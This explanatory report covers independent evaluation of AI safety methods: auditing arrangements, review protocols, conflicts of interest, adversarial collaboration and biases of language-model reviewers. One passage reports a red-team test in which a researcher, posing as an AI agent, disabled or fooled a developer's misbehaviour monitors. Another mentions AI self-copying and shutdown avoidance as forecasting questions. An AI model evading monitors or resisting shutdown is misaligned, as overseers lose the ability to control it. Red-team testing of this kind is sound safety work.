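The proposal has 48 authors, including three from METR and two from Apollo Research, both evaluators that could gain from more auditing. They also include Anka Reuel, who co-led the study of social impact reporting, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a policy of "trust but verify". Reuel helped to write that report too. A reviewer who counted the three documents as separate votes for outside evaluation would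 count some people more than once.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects mainly to laws under which developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. The essay favours compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. That incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, since an insurer cannot lose more than the policy limit or its own capital.

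Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour, a test that an outsider with only public access could not have run. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

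In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more outside evaluation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see far more than visiting ones, but they may rely more on the company's goodwill. Their independence will depend on whether the company can end the arrangement or stop them from publishing.

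Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes the use of an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. Illinois goes further and legally requires developers to undergo audits from 2028. A legal requirement makes audits harder to avoid, but the rules must also settle who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the auditor may publish.

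## Review procedures that limit a reviewer's influence

Outside evaluators and auditors can have commitments too, so choosing the right person to review a safety method is not enough. Several procedures limit the choices a reviewer can make after seeing the results, or at least make those choices visible. Most of the evidence on how well these procedures work comes from medicine and psychology.

### Registering the plan

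A reviewer who registers a protocol publishes her question, search terms, inclusion rules, outcomes and planned analysis before she starts. She can still change the plan, but readers can find out that she did. *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* (Kirkham, Altman and Williamson, 2010) compared 288 new Cochrane reviews of health care with their protocols. At least one outcome had changed in 64 of the reviews (22%), and only four of those gave a reason.

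In 48 reviews, the change affected a primary outcome, the kind on which a review bases its main conclusion. Authors could recall a reason for the change in 28 of these reviews. Many of the reasons were respectable, such as advice from an editor, but in eight cases the authors had made the change after reading the trials' results, and they did not mention it in any of the eight reviews.

When reviewers added a primary outcome or promoted one from a lower rank, the pooled result was significant in 14 of 26 analyses, compared with 67 of 206 where they had changed nothing (relative risk 1.66, interval 1.10 to 2.49). Bias may not explain all of that gap, because researchers may measure important outcomes more often, which gives a meta-analysis more power.

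Reviewers seem to have become better at keeping to their protocols. Kirkham and colleagues cite an earlier study that found outcomes had changed from the protocol in 81% of Cochrane reviews from 2000. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, a more recent study of reviews on a form of light therapy, found that 29 of 129 registered reviews departed from their protocols, six of them in major ways. But registration exposes a change only if somebody compares the protocol with the finished review.

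The strictest form of registration, the *registered report*, applies to primary studies. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees publication whatever the result, provided that the researchers follow the agreed methods. More than 300 journals offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. It was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find, because studies with 80% power would have supported only 80% of the hypotheses even if every one had been true.

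O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. The gap is smaller in studies that include looser kinds of registration. *Preregistration in practice* cites two such studies. One found positive results in 64% of registered papers and 79% of others, and the other found them in 48% and 66%. The guarantee of publication may therefore matter more than registration itself. But researchers chose the format themselves, and some may have used registered reports for hypotheses they already doubted.

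These comparisons are of primary studies, so they do not show that registering a review makes it more accurate. Even a reviewer who follows a perfect protocol will produce a far too favourable review if 96% of the published studies are favourable. A specialist who already knows the existing studies when she registers her rules should report the results of later studies separately, because she could not have chosen the rules to suit the later ones.

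### Coding without names or results

In a careful review, two people extract the data independently and then compare their entries to catch careless mistakes. If each coder misreads 5% of entries and their errors are independent, both will misread the same entry only 0.25% of the time. However, the comparison does not catch errors that come from beliefs the coders share. Two advocates of AI debate, for example, might both excuse the same weak baseline, and their agreement would make the coding look reliable. A review team should therefore pair coders who disagree about the method.

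Reviewers can also hide the authors' names and the results from the coders. In experiments by Koehler and Mahoney, scientists rated identical methods more highly when they liked the results, which is a good reason to hide the results. *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions* reports that assessors who could not see authors and institutions gave different ratings from those who could, but that best practice remains uncertain because hiding the information takes time and money. The difference in ratings also doesn't show which set is more accurate.

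In AI safety, a paper's results are easier to hide than its identity, because anyone who knows the field will recognise SafeChain from a description of its training data. A colleague can give the coders only the methods section, with the scores removed, and ask which baselines the authors used, how many settings they tried for each method, and who wrote the test prompts. The coders commit to their answers before they see which method won.

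### Money and reviewers' own studies

Cochrane's current policy, *Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020), took effect in October 2020. It requires at least two-thirds of a review's authors to be free of conflicts, as AusDoc reported in *Cochrane cracks down on conflicts of interest*. The previous minimum was half.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. As described earlier, reviews by authors with financial conflicts reach favourable conclusions about twice as often as other reviews. That does not show that two-thirds is a better threshold than half. A limit on numbers also can't stop one respected member from persuading the rest.

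Cochrane is more lenient about beliefs. Its consultation of members and others drew nearly 1,000 survey responses. People wanted authors to declare more of their non-financial interests but generally felt that these should not prevent anyone from writing a review. *Cochrane Survey*, a patient forum thread, quotes a 2019 announcement that takes the same position.

Reviewers who worked on one of the included studies have a more specific stake. A set of example cases from Cochrane (2023) lists such involvement as a separate category, alongside employment and patents. A team can use such a reviewer's expertise while someone else decides whether her study qualifies, extracts its results and looks for its flaws. For instance, the inventor of a safety method could explain how the software works without assessing her own experiment.

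### Are beliefs a conflict of interest?

In 2005, a Scottish judge ruled against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to their research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to show how concern about beliefs can distract people from financial interests.

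They propose three tests for a conflict of interest. First, a researcher must be able in principle to eliminate it. She can sell shares, for example, but cannot undo her training. Second, it must push results in a consistent direction. Third, its influence must be able to spread far beyond one person, as when an industry funds much of a field. They argue that intellectual commitments generally fail these tests, and they classify working on a study included in a review as an interest rather than a conflict.

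Excluding people for their opinions can also bias a committee. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration kept off advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert was excluded for supporting a product. In AI safety, a rule against reviewers with published opinions on the debate method would remove both Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented it, and the critics who pointed out that its usual baseline is weak.

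Other sources treat beliefs as a more serious concern. *Understanding “interests”* says that non-financial conflicts have been studied less than financial ones, but that growing evidence shows they can cause problems. Marc Rodwin, cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, counts allegiance to a viewpoint as a "conflicting loyalty".

The code of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, described in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, counted a clear opinion about a treatment as a personal interest, even if the person had reached it through research. By that standard, anyone who had tested an AI safety method and obtained a clear answer would have an interest to declare.

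Bero and Grundy are persuasive about exclusion but less persuasive about inventors. They say nobody can predict which way an interest will bias a scientist, because a scientist can seek glory on either side of a debate. That is true of ambition in general, but a reviewer who invented the method under review is obviously likely to favor it. She can't undo the invention, but colleagues can assess her study instead, so excluding her from the review is not the only remedy.

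Their suggestion for handling beliefs would also work for inventors. Panel members would write statements about their background and views, and the organisers would choose people with contrasting opinions and publish a summary of the statements. Bero is not neutral about the relative importance of money, since she co-wrote the study of tobacco-funded reviews described earlier.

### Testing whether allegiance predicts results

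A reviewer can use declarations of allegiance as data. Before looking at any results, two coders might give each study a score of 2 if its authors invented the method, 1 if they had previously advocated it, 0 if they had no visible stake, and −2 if they had invented a rival. The reviewer then fits a *meta-regression*, which extends the random-effects model:

yᵢ = b₀ + b₁Aᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the allegiance score of study *i*. The slope b₁ estimates how much the effect grows with each point of allegiance, and b₀ estimates the effect when allegiance is zero. The other terms have the same meaning as before.

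The analysis needs many studies. Suppose ten come from inventors and ten from outsiders, each study has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, and the true effects within each group also vary by 0.2. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.13. The true difference would have to be about 0.35 for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and many effects in this field are likely to be smaller than that. A non-significant slope is therefore weak evidence that allegiance doesn't matter.

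Reporting b₀ as the corrected effect when the slope is significant can remove a real benefit from the estimate. Suppose a safety method reduces harmful answers by 20 percentage points if a team sets it up properly and by 5 if it does not. Inventors always set it up properly, but only a third of outsiders do. The average reduction is then 20 points in the inventors' studies and 10 in the outsiders'. The adjusted estimate would be 10 points, although a developer who followed the inventors' instructions would get 20.

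The same gap would appear if the true reduction were ten points and the inventors had published only their best runs, in which case the adjusted figure would be right. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations, so the coders should also record whether outsiders used the inventors' code and settings. If outsiders who used them got similar results to the inventors, poor set-up is the likelier explanation. If there are too few such studies to tell, a reviewer should report the inventors' average, the outsiders' average and the overall average, without presenting any one of them as correct.

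### Opponents who agree on a test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a decisive test together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The main advantage is that neither side can easily dismiss the method after seeing the result.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), for example, describes two registered studies with 6,181 people in the United States that tested three hypotheses about how political ideology relates to rigid beliefs. The collaborators needed a shared definition of rigidity, so they defined it as how poorly people updated their beliefs in response to evidence.

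The SafeChain and *Safety Tax* researchers could agree on the models, benchmarks and judge in the same way. They could also set thresholds, for example that a drop of more than five points on GPQA would count as serious and a drop of less than two would not. Without such thresholds, both sides could claim that a three-point drop proved them right. The procedure fails if one side refuses to take part, or if the two sides can agree only on a test too weak to show that either is wrong.

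The best-known example in AI concerns the risk of catastrophe and did not test any safety method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists, while nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with strong records of predicting events. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

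| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's forecast was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and 167 times as high at the end. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. Lack of effort probably does not explain why the gap remained so large, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

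One of the best questions the Forecasting Research Institute found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap in forecasts.

The exercise is evidence that committed people may converge very little even when they understand each other. But the sample was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped recruit the worried group.

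A dispute over a safety method should be easier to settle than one about the year 2100, because researchers can run the deciding experiment within weeks. Even if the two sides disagree about how to interpret the result, readers will have the result of an experiment that both sides helped design.

### Handing the review to a language model

A language model may be a biased reviewer even though it has no career to protect, because models can favour their own writing. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own text and preferred it, and that the better they recognised it, the stronger their preference.

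Later work suggests that much of the measured preference of models for their own answers has another cause. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that prefers its own work should choose its own wrong answers more often than the other model's.

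On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of the vote on average, 6.5 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own 30.0%, 6.5 points less than it gave to others'. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. However, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on a test of helpfulness.

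Using a different model as judge may not remove the problem. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research suggesting that models favour text that resembles what they have learned to write, whoever wrote it. If so, a reviewing model might favour papers drafted with a similar model. Most of these experiments compare short answers, so they do not show how much the preference would affect a review of research papers. The concern is more direct when a developer uses its own model to judge safety methods the model designed, as Anthropic did in its study of automated researchers.

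Overstated conclusions are a better-documented problem. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that dropped a number or qualifier, changed a past-tense result into a present-tense generalisation, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "The training reduced harmful answers in three models" might become "the training makes models safer".

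They also tested whether telling a model to avoid inaccuracies helped. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
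| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Five of the six models drew more broad conclusions after being given the instruction. Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, cut the odds of broad conclusions by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have.

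The measure is strict because it counts even a change from "reduced" to "reduces", and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so the percentages may not apply to a review written today. But the experiment shows why a reviewer should test the model she plans to use and can't assume that an instruction to be accurate will help.

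A committed reviewer can also influence a model's review by trying several models and prompts and keeping the summary she prefers. Models are better suited to searching and data extraction under fixed rules, as in *AutoAnalysis*, because people can check each entry against the source paper.

### A protocol for one contested method

A team reviewing a single safety method could proceed as follows.

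1. Ask one narrow question that names the method, the baseline, the outcome and the type of model. For example: how much does SafeChain training change the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on GPQA, compared with the same model before training? State the smallest change that would affect a decision.
2. Choose a chair with no stake in the method or its rivals, and include at least one advocate and one critic. Everyone declares money, inventions, earlier papers and public opinions. Nobody assesses their own study or a direct competitor's.
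3. Register the search terms, inclusion rules, main outcome and analysis, along with a list of the studies that the team already knows. Let the advocate and the critic object before the plan is final.
4. Search full texts, including tables where the method appears only as a baseline, and ask research groups for unpublished results.
5. Have two coders with different views record the methods of each study before they see its results. They should note the authors' allegiance, how much tuning each method received, and which models, benchmarks and judges the studies share.
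6. Calculate an effect size and its uncertainty for every study that allows it. Pool the effects that are similar enough, and otherwise report their range. Give the worst result as well as the average, and never count studies by significance.
7. Report inventors' and outsiders' results separately as well as together. If they differ, compare how each group set up the method before blaming allegiance.
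8. If a language model helps, fix the model, prompt and settings in the protocol. Check a random sample of its data entries, and check every sentence of its conclusions against the papers.
9. Publish the data, the code and a dated list of departures from the protocol, with reasons. Let the advocate and the critic each add a short reply, and say which new result would change the conclusion.
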